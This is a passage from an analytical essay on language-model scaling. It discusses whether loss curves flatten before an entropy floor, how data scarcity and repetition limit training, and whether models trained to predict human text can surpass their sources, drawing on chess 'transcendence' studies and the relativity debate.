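Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. In a corpus of a few trillion tokens, a run of 4,095 tokens will almost never occur twice, so each such context has exactly one continuation, and the entropy of the next token, as counted in that corpus, is zero. They conclude that a formula that allows a floor near zero may better describe models with long contexts.

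This argument is weak because it concerns a finite corpus, which a large enough model could memorise. The same reasoning would apply to a record of a trillion coin tosses. Almost every run of 4,095 tosses in it would be unique, so a model that had memorised the record could predict each next toss perfectly. But its loss on new tosses could not average less than one bit per toss. Luo and colleagues accept that an idealised source of endless text may have positive entropy. Loss on unseen code depends on that source, so the uniqueness of contexts in the training corpus is not evidence about its floor.

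The floor could still approach zero for very long contexts if the entropy of new text keeps falling as the context grows, as Hilberg suggested. But the floor for any particular context length could be well above zero.

### How text, tokeniser and context move the floor

A floor is specific to one distribution of text, one tokenizer and one context length. Changing any of these can raise or lower the loss without making the model worse or better.

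The floor depends most obviously on the text being predicted. Luo and colleagues found that code generally had a lower loss than natural language across a wide range of model and data sizes. If the floor were 1.8 nats per token for a collection of web pages and 0.2 for a collection of code, a mixture with equal numbers of tokens from each would have a floor of about 1.0, though neither kind of text would have become more predictable. Text from a single source also changes over time, as people write about new events and adopt new words, so a floor measured on pages from 2019 may not hold for pages written today.

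The floor on loss per token depends on the tokeniser, because longer tokens carry more information. On C4, Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.79 characters per token for one of their models and 4.65 for another. If the text had an entropy of 0.6 bits per character, the floor would be 1.99 nats per token with the first tokeniser and 1.93 with the second. That 0.06-nat difference is more than a third of Chinchilla's excess loss under the refit. Reporting loss per byte or per character largely avoids this problem.

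A longer context can only lower the floor. During training, developers usually average the loss over every position in the context window, from tokens with almost no preceding text to tokens with a full window. The floor under this average is the average of H_n over the same positions. Enlarging the window adds positions with low entropy, which brings the average down. How far it can fall is unknown, because the curves that Scheibner and colleagues measured stop at about 10,000 characters. One of their models, Llama 3.2, can accept 128,000 tokens, or roughly 600,000 characters.

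The floor depends as much on what the context contains as on its length. A report of a football match is much easier to predict if a list of the goals and scorers comes before it. When a developer gives a model a search tool or a set of reference documents, the floor for its answers changes because the model is predicting them from different information.

### Certain saturation at an unknown date

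On a fixed distribution with a fixed context, the loss must eventually saturate, wherever the floor is. The loss cannot be negative, so improvements of any given size must run out, however much text and computation developers have. If a model the size of Chinchilla has a loss of 1.97 nats, as the refit implies, later models can improve on it by 0.01 nats at most 197 times if the floor is zero, and only about 15 times if the floor is 1.82.

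It is hard to estimate when they will run out. In the Chinchilla example, the estimates of 5 million and 2.5 billion times more computation differ by a factor of about 500, and both assume that a power law fitted to fairly small models holds far outside the range of the experiments. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had the same difficulty when they estimated how large models must be before a pair of them predicts better than one model of twice the size. For the Pythia models, varying the assumed floor within the range they considered plausible changed the estimate from about 3 trillion parameters per model to 1.6 quadrillion.

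## Do loss curves flatten before the floor is reached?

A run has saturated early only if its final loss is higher than the scaling law predicted. A fair test needs a prediction made before the run, because researchers can adjust a formula afterwards to fit almost any curve.

### Predictions made before training

Marin, an open project at Open Athena, publishes its predictions in advance. For its Delphi suite, the team fitted a scaling law to small models and used it to forecast the loss of larger ones. *About Delphi*, a copy of the model description hosted by the company FriendliAI, says that the largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 arithmetic operations. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which relied on runs with 300 times less computation.

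Since much of the loss is floor, the fair comparison is between the forecast error and the expected improvement. The refitted Chinchilla constants from the previous section put a model with Delphi's size and data roughly 0.22 nats above its floor, and one trained with 300 times less computation roughly 0.60 nats above it. The expected improvement is then about 0.38 nats, while the forecast error, 0.2% of the loss, is only 0.004 nats. If the loss had stalled halfway through the expected improvement, the error would have been nearly 50 times as large.

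The result applies to a particular kind of training. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes a smaller model in the suite, notes that the text was mostly English web pages and the recipe aims for the lowest loss on a given computing budget. Developers who expect a model to be used heavily often train a smaller one for longer instead.

The team's second test was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. Training it also took 10^23 operations. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast of 2.252, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the result was within 1% of it. This is a looser test than the first, because 1% of the loss is more than 0.02 nats. Backlist, a site that republished Liang's post, describes the result as better than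 the forecast.

A third run is much larger, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion tokens. It needs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, 25 times as many as the largest Delphi model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the team published a forecast at launch of the model's final score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well models predict text. A couple of weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the predictions, but only about a sixth of the planned schedule was complete. Pre-training ended on 5 November 2026, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). The full loss curve is hard to interpret because the team changed the data mixture twice and lengthened the context twice, and such changes can move the loss independently of scale.

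Some forecasts have overestimated loss, the opposite of the error that early saturation would cause. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) used a fit like Hoffmann and colleagues' as a baseline, and it predicted too high a loss for the largest models tested, which had about 1.07 billion parameters. The simpler formula that Luo and colleagues tested on program code also overestimated loss.

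### What is public about the largest models

Companies rarely publish loss curves for their leading models, let alone forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but it disclosed neither the model's size nor the total computation. Outsiders have to guess even the scale of the frontier models of 2026. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is 13,000 times the computation used for the largest Delphi model.

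Forecasts also become less certain the further they extrapolate, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the fitted exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted excess loss is wrong by about 6% after a 300-fold extrapolation and by about 10% after a 13,000-fold one. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this, and a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve. The published tests are good evidence against early saturation up to about 10^23 operations, but there is little public evidence either way for the largest models.

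### The slowdown within a single run

A loss curve can bend sharply during training even when there is no shortage of text. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) measured where this happens in models of different sizes. The table gives some of the results, with loss in nats.

| Model | Training steps before the slowdown | Loss at the slowdown | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
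| 14 million parameters | 5,198 | 4.08 | 3.86 |
| 144 million parameters | 4,712 | 3.35 | 2.92 |
| 472 million parameters | 3,653 | 3.24 | 2.69 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,106 | 2.89 | 2.38 |
| OLMo-7B | 3,885 | 2.66 | 2.02 |

The larger models reached a lower loss before their improvement slowed, and they improved faster afterwards. At the fitted rates, ten times as many steps would cut the smallest model's loss by about 4% and OLMo-7B's by about 12%. Someone who saw only the smallest model's curve might conclude that little more could be learned from the text. The paper attributes the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which progress on some examples makes performance on others worse.

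Because such bends are normal, a departure from the usual shape is a better warning sign. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that, after rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes follow the same trajectory. In three of four tests, extrapolating along this trajectory estimated the final loss much better than the current loss did. The main failure was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a very large batch size, whose curve was noisy for the first 60% of training.

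### How much human text there is

A forecast for a larger dataset assumes that the developer can find the extra text. Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Marin's 18 trillion tokens are about 6% of the central estimate.

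The LessWrong post arrives at a similar date by a different method. It estimates that a frontier model of 2026 has enough text, but that one of 2028, trained with 15 times the computation, would need 4.5 times as much text as is available. With enough text, the extra computation and a more efficient design would together equal a 30-fold increase in computation. The post's guess is that the shortage might reduce this to about 20-fold. These are one person's rough figures, but they suggest that a shortage would slow progress before stopping it.

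### Repeating the same text

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula cannot describe this, because it counts new and repeated tokens the same way. It also predicts that a larger model always has a lower loss, but a model too large for its dataset overfits.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less. They described the decline by replacing the token count with an effective amount of data:

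D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The formula gives the following values.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| No limit | 16.4 times |

By this measure, repeating the data would fairly easily cover the 4.5-fold shortfall in the LessWrong estimate. But repetition cannot make a dataset worth more than about 16 times its size in new data, so the loss would eventually flatten even though a larger sample would still lower it.

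That limit depends partly on the training recipe. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With standard settings, more passes over the data and larger models eventually led to overfitting. When they raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to about 30 times its usual level, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. They estimated that also combining the predictions of several models could, at best, lower the loss to what their baseline would reach with about five times as much text. Nobody has shown the same gain with trillions of tokens.

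*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested whether small experiments can predict the effects of repetition. It fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the losses of models with 60 to 600 million parameters trained for up to 64 passes over the data. The typical error was about 8%, compared with about 5% on the runs used for the fit. The paper describes this as a clean transfer across scales, but an 8% error on a loss of 3 nats is about a quarter of a nat, so the law could easily miss a moderate flattening. Delphi's forecast was about 40 times more accurate, though it did not cover heavy repetition.

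### Continuing from an overtrained model

Early flattening can also come from the model's own history. Developers often save computation by continuing from an existing model instead of starting again. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied this in over 450 runs with base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They first trained each base model on D₁ tokens of web text. In the second stage, they trained it on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics, or enlarged it and continued with web text. The final loss followed this law:

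L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A longer first stage lets the second stage start from a lower loss, through the factor D₁^(−α₁), but it also shrinks the exponent of D₂ to α₂ − α₃ log D₁, so each additional token in the second stage helps less. For example, if a longer first stage lowered this exponent from 0.15 to 0.12, ten times as much second-stage text would remove 24% of the excess loss instead of 29%.

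The fitted α₃ was 0.004 for code, 0.017 for mathematics, and 0.017 for enlarging a model by stacking copies of its layers. The law predicted runs left out of the fit better than simpler formulas did. When Liew and Kato removed the α₃ term, the typical error rose from 0.0028 to 0.0078 for stacked models but only from 0.0016 to 0.0021 for code.

With natural logarithms and D₁ counted in single tokens, the printed coefficients for stacking would make the exponent negative after about a billion first-stage tokens. But the standard run for that model used about 9 billion, and second-stage training still lowered the loss, so the coefficients are presumably for a different logarithm or unit.

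One comparison shows that this flattening does not come from the text. Liew and Kato stacked a 0.5-billion-parameter model to make a 1-billion-parameter one, and compared it with a model of the same size trained from scratch on the same web text. The stacked model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it, so there was still more to learn from the text and the stacked model was learning it more slowly. Overtrained models also had larger gradients (the values used to adjust the parameters during training), which Liew and Kato take as a sign that the models' parameters are in a region where further training is difficult.

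The law also predicts that a base model with a short first stage will eventually beat one with a long first stage, given the same second stage. To test this, Liew and Kato trained a stacked model made from the 15-million-parameter base on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs hid any difference. They saw no crossover in the larger stacked model either. The law therefore describes a slowdown over the range they measured, but whether it holds beyond that range is unconfirmed.

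### Choosing the examples

Choosing the training examples can make a learner improve faster than a power law, as Sorscher and colleagues reported in 2022. Suppose, for example, that a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 using numbers labelled "above" or "below". With D random examples, the uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/D, so narrowing it to a thousandth takes about a thousand examples. If the learner always picks the middle of the remaining gap, each example halves the gap, and ten examples are enough.

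In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, a simple classifier benefits in a similar way. If it trains on the most informative examples, and discards a larger share of the pool as the pool grows, its error can fall exponentially with the number of examples it keeps. Their practical results were for image classifiers. It was better to keep hard examples when data was plentiful and easy ones when it was scarce.

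Selection reduces the number of training examples, and so the computation, but it still needs a large pool to select from, which is a drawback when text is scarce. To find a number inside a gap of one thousandth, for example, the learner has to look through about a thousand random numbers.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fitted separate scaling laws to language models trained on differently selected parts of the same web collection. One selection kept the 10% of the text that best matched the target tasks. Each fit was still a power law plus a constant, the form Hoffmann and colleagues used. The results therefore support the claim that selection can improve a language model's scaling curve, but not that it can stop the curve from following a power law. The benefit grows with scale if selection raises the exponent, but stays the same if selection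 only halves the computation needed to reach any given loss.

Strict selection also means that training starts repeating text sooner. Keeping a tenth of a collection of 10 trillion tokens leaves 1 trillion, and a run as long as Marin's largest would pass over it 18 times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those passes would be worth about 11 trillion tokens of new text, so the selected text would have to be considerably better than the rest to make up for the repetition.

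### Running out of samples before running out of structure

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model of unlimited size trained once on all 300 trillion tokens in the Epoch AI estimate would have a loss about 0.04 nats per token above the floor with the original constants, and about 0.01 with the refitted ones. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the experiments, but if they are roughly right, the supply of text could run out when the average loss is already close to its floor.

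The average gap can be small while a great deal of structure is still unlearned, because rare patterns hardly affect the average. If each pattern matters once in 100 trillion tokens, and not knowing it adds 5 nats to the loss when it does, a gap of 0.01 nats could come from 200 billion such patterns. Each would appear only about three times in the whole stock of text, which may be too few for the model to learn it, and repeating the text would show the same three examples again. In that case, the loss would stop falling for lack of samples while most of the patterns were still unlearned, and more text from the same source could reveal them.

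## Does a floor under the loss put a ceiling on ability?

A model at the loss floor would give every possible next token its true probability. Its abilities could still differ from those of the people who wrote its training text, because predicting people is a different task from performing like them. Prediction may require abilities that the writers lacked, and a model can predict most text well and still be poor at the tasks its developers care about.

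### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a predictor sometimes has to be more intelligent than the person who wrote the text. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model that reads the page sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89.

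A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to factor the product. The product still determines its factors, so in principle they add nothing to the loss floor. There are about 10^297 primes of that length, so a model that could only guess among them would have a loss of about 680 nats on the first factor. To reach the floor, it would need an ability that the author of the list didn't have. Yudkowsky argues that nothing in the training objective limits a predictor to the intelligence of the writer, though he does not expect language models to factor large numbers.

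His other examples are more ordinary. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to report what happened, while a model has to predict it from the earlier sections. A writer may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a good understanding of that person.

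These examples differ in how much ability they reward. If nothing in a paper's earlier sections indicates how the experiment came out, the result is part of the text's entropy, and even a perfect predictor can only give accurate odds. But a model that understood the chemistry better than the authors did could predict some results that surprised them, and so achieve a lower loss.

### People against models at next-token prediction

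People are rather bad at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 participants guess passages from OpenWebText one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. Participants averaged 29% accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same collection, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant.

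Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%. They may have been held back because they weren't used to tokens that are only fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably.

Accuracy depends only on a model's top guess, not the rest of its probabilities, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. Because people can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, participants compared two at a time. They saw a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. The true token's probability can be calculated from such comparisons. If the only alternatives were half as likely and a quarter as likely as the true token, its probability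 would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum over all tokens from a sample of likely ones.

People also did worse than GPT-2 models by this measure. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 120 passages, participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. Part of their high loss probably reflects difficulty expressing probabilities rather than difficulty with language.

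The comparison matters because GPT-2 was much worse than people at writing. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to consider all of them and estimate how likely each one is, including those that depend on obscure facts or personal habits. So by 2022 models were better than people at the task they were trained on but still worse at many tasks people care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

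### How close to perfect a model has to come

The replies to Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly question whether perfect prediction is relevant. One commenter sees no reason to think that existing architectures could ever predict text perfectly, given realistic limits on their size and training data. Another disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the models' training task is harder than being a human. This commenter argues that human brains also predict what their senses will report, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, so the comparison only makes sense for a specified level of performance, such as predicting text as well as GPT-4 does.

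Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that a system trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text. His argument refutes that claim. The loss keeps rewarding better inference after a model passes human level, so the objective itself does not impose a human ceiling. But an objective can reward an ability that no model ever acquires. For example, the ability to factor large numbers would lower the loss on a few web pages, but training will almost certainly never produce it.

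Another objection, which a commenter attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that generating text differs from predicting human text. In training, the model sees only context written by people, but when it generates text, the context increasingly consists of its own output. If it wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, it may continue as if the capture were real, and its later moves will make less and less sense. Others replied that people also make mistakes while working and then correct them. The commenter had little success getting the ChatGPT of 2023 to recognise its own illegal chess moves, but that was a limitation of one system, and a model that can check and revise its work need not let errors accumulate.

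### Small gains in loss, large gains in ability

Because errors accumulate, a tiny change in loss can also make a large difference to ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each depending on one decisive token, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. If the errors are independent and the model cannot correct them, its chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the hundredth power.

| Accuracy per step | Loss on each decisive token (nats) | Chance of completing 100 steps |
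|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls by only 0.009 nats, but the success rate rises from about a third to nine-tenths. Someone who looked only at the loss might think the model had nearly stopped improving.

This kind of arithmetic is part of a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) attributed much of the sharpness to tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. Even if this is right, someone who needs a working program or a valid proof has good reason to use such a test.

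Rare skills can be even less visible in the loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a hard mathematical argument, and a model that cannot follow such arguments has a loss 1 nat higher on those tokens than a model that can. Learning to follow them would lower its average loss by 0.0001 nats. This is less than a thousandth of the excess loss that the refitted Chinchilla constants give for a model of Chinchilla's size. Two models could therefore have almost the same average loss even though one was much better at mathematics.

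The same calculation suggests that a model may never learn the skill. Training reduces the average loss fastest by improving the predictions the model needs to make most often, and hard mathematics competes with sports results, celebrity news and the habits of particular forums. According to the skill theory of Michaud and colleagues, a model learns such a rare skill late, and its developer could run out of text or money before then.

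Developers can avoid much of this problem by changing the mix of training text. If hard mathematics made up one token in 100, learning it would lower the loss by 0.01 nats instead of 0.0001, and the model would see far more examples of it. Text that people find difficult can also be easy to predict. Luo and colleagues found that program code generally had a lower loss than ordinary language, and a mathematical proof may be easier to predict than a personal blog full of unfamiliar names.

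A power law in the loss doesn't by itself imply any useful ability. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks and found that the loss closely followed a power law, but even a perfect model of a random walk can only generate random walks. Maloney, Roberts and Sully obtained scaling laws in a model whose features were chosen at random and never learned. Language models gain useful abilities as their loss falls because the patterns left to learn in text include facts, arithmetic and ways of reasoning. A scaling law for loss cannot show which of these patterns a model will learn next.

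### How well loss and computation predict test scores

Within a single family of models, lower loss usually comes with better test results, and developers have used small models to forecast the scores of larger ones, as OpenAI reported doing for a set of programming problems in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Comparisons between families are less reliable. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the relationship between a model's loss on one collection of text and its loss on test questions depended substantially on the training text. Models with the same training loss can therefore have quite different abilities.

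*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found only a weak relation between pre-training loss and test scores. Its own analysis relates scores to the computation used in pre-training, which is an imperfect substitute for loss because models trained on different texts with the same computation can have different losses. Using about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, the paper estimates, for each of six tests, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training computation, after instruction training and other later stages.

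Among models with only pre-training, those trained with more computation often scored lower than those trained with less. For models with later training, the upper limit on scores rose much more steadily with computation. Models with only pre-training were close to that limit on a test of broad knowledge but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Much of what pre-training had made possible apparently did not show up in their scores.

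The relation was also more stable for some abilities than for others. On four of the tests, the share of models that fell below a limit estimated from the previous period's models was within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the earlier limit more often than expected, so that limit was too low for them. Better training text, better later training or both could explain why developers were getting better mathematical performance from the same amount of pre-training computation.

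These fits cannot show that ability has a ceiling. The researchers modelled scores with an S-shaped curve that flattens at high levels of computation. Test scores must eventually flatten because they cannot exceed 100%, but a model that answers every question on a test correctly may still improve on harder ones.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

Chess offers a direct test of whether a model can outperform the people it learned from, because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the term transcendence for a model that performs better than the best individual source of its training data. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models learned to predict the text of each game,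 character by character, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a program uses a model's probabilities to choose each token. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model gave it. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and close to zero the program nearly always picks the most likely one.

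At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

A short proof explains the failure at a temperature of 1. If every player is equally likely to have produced the move in any given position, a perfect imitator chooses each move with the players' average probability, so its expected score is the average of theirs. An average cannot be higher than the highest value in it, so the imitator cannot do better than the best player.

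The proof doesn't apply at low temperatures. Suppose that in some position every player plays the right move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. The right move is the most likely one, so a program that always takes the most likely move is always right. If every player instead makes the same bad move 60% of the time, the program is always wrong. The table shows how often the program plays the right move in each case, assuming the model has learned the players' probabilities perfectly.

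| | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 30% | 43% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.75 | 51% | 37% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |
| Loss floor (nats per move) | 1.75 | 0.67 |

The height of the loss floor has very little to do with how well a model can play. Perfect play is possible in the case with the higher floor. The floor is higher there because the mistakes are scattered and hard to predict, but they are also easy to outvote. A shared mistake lowers the floor because it is easier to predict, but voting can't remove it.

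Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real games. They took 100 games between the model trained on the weakest players and Stockfish's easiest level, and compared the moves the model would choose at different temperatures. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move and to identify the best moves.

| Temperature | Average estimated chance of winning | Best move chosen | One of the five best moves chosen |
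|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain in the chance of winning was only about two percentage points per move. It was close to zero in many positions but more than five points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

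### Why the strongest training set did not help

The theory requires the players' errors to be diverse. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity by calculating how evenly moves were spread over the legal options in positions for which the data contained more than 100 moves. Players rated up to 1,000 had the most varied moves, followed by those rated up to 1,300 and then 1,500. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1,500-rated player compared with a 2,000-rated one. Stronger players may share misconceptions that a vote would preserve.

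The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from only three datasets, and the measure excludes most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. All three models had the same small network and had to track the game without being given the board position. A rating of around 1,500 may have been the highest such a network could reach, in which case more varied games by stronger players would not have helped.

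The main result is still a clear counterexample to the claim that a model cannot outperform the humans it imitates. But those humans were weak players, and far better human players exist. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. Their theory also assumes that the model meets the same kinds of situations in use as in training.

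### Drawing on different experts

A model can also outperform each of its sources when they know different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. Skill denoising removes independent errors, as in the chess experiment. Skill selection follows the best-informed source on each topic. Skill generalisation combines knowledge from several sources to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

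To test denoising outside chess, they built a network of facts about fictional people and places, and created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2 on short paragraphs written from the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

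Real people often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know well, which makes a simple vote unreliable. Skill selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, averaging 60% across the two. If 80% of the text about each field comes from its expert, a perfect imitator of that text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time in both fields.

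This imitator beats both people even at a temperature of 1. The proof from the chess experiment does not rule this out, because it assumes that every source is equally likely to write about every situation. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally often about both fields, the imitator's accuracy would fall to 60%, the same as theirs. If each wrote 80% of the text about the other's field, the imitator's accuracy would be 42%.

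Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this kind of transcendence requires one expert's advantage on a question to be positively related to how much more often that expert writes about it. In their experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other topics. The internet probably meets this condition better for technical subjects such as cryptography than for subjects on which everyone has an opinion.

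Generalisation was much harder. The researchers asked questions that required two linked facts, such as the birthplace of a certain person's employer, where no single expert knew both. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on the individual facts and on up to 80,000 two-step examples that single experts could answer. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the new two-step questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have got 20% right.

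Expressing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact before it answered raised the score much more, to over 60%. Writing out the steps turns the problem into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step. The 34% limit therefore came partly from how the model had to answer, since the facts it needed were already in its training text and it could recall nearly all of them separately.

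## Can a model go beyond what its training data contain?

Abreu and colleagues' linked questions tested only whether a model could combine facts it had already learned. In the most interesting versions of the confinement claim, a model can combine facts this way but cannot arrive at a concept that its training text lacks.

### Relativity as a test case

Misra (2025), in *Language models*, imagines training a model on physics written before 1915 and giving it unlimited computation. He predicts that it would never derive Einstein's relativity. He thinks it could refine Newtonian calculations and connect existing results in creative ways, but could not reject absolute time, the assumption that time is the same for all observers, and propose spacetime instead. In his view, that requires a new conceptual structure, and a model can only work within an existing one.

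A 1915 cut-off is too late to test whether a model can give up absolute time. Einstein abandoned absolute time in 1905, in his special theory of relativity, so the training text would have to end before then. Hermann Minkowski united space and time in 1908, so physics written before 1915 lacked only the general theory, Einstein's explanation of gravity as the curvature of spacetime, which he completed in November 1915.

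Misra links his prediction to experiments in which transformers came within 0.1 bits of the uncertainty that exact Bayesian inference gives. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, whatever the evidence. If training fixed a model's list of hypotheses and relativity was not on it, Misra's prediction would follow.

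It isn't clear that training fixes such a list. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so even a model trained only on text from before 1905 would give some probability to the full text of Einstein's 1905 paper, but that probability would be tiny. If each of 10,000 tokens had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of the whole text would be 10^(−10,000), and random sampling would in practice never produce it. A model could produce the paper only through intermediate steps that were each reasonably likely, and it would need some way to recognise which steps were improvements. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether a model could do this.

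### A leap to new premises

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising observation, as when a doctor sees an unusual rash and suspects a particular infection. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but he argues that general relativity required abduction.

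He says induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's laws were already extremely accurate, which left almost no error to learn from. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A model trained to reduce its prediction error would have improved very little by replacing Newton's laws.

In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations for general relativity, then rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Correcting the mistake took two years. Zahavy thinks a modern model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly find errors like this and derive the theory. But deduction cannot supply the assumptions. The most important one, that gravity is locally indistinguishable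 from acceleration, came to Einstein when he imagined a person falling from a roof. Zahavy concludes that models trained on text cannot come up with such an assumption because they have no physical experience to simulate, and he proposes training them in interactive simulated worlds.

This is a plausible account of how Einstein did it, but it does not show that his was the only way. The text of the time also contained more relevant evidence than the argument assumes. Physicists had published measurements showing that inertial mass and gravitational mass agree to about one part in a billion, a coincidence that Newton's theory did not explain. They had also published the conflict between absolute time and the equations of electromagnetism, and Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly flag this conflict much as it flags a bug in code. He even counts proposing a field theory of gravity, modelled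 on electromagnetism, as deduction. The remaining leap is choosing which assumption to replace and what to replace it with.

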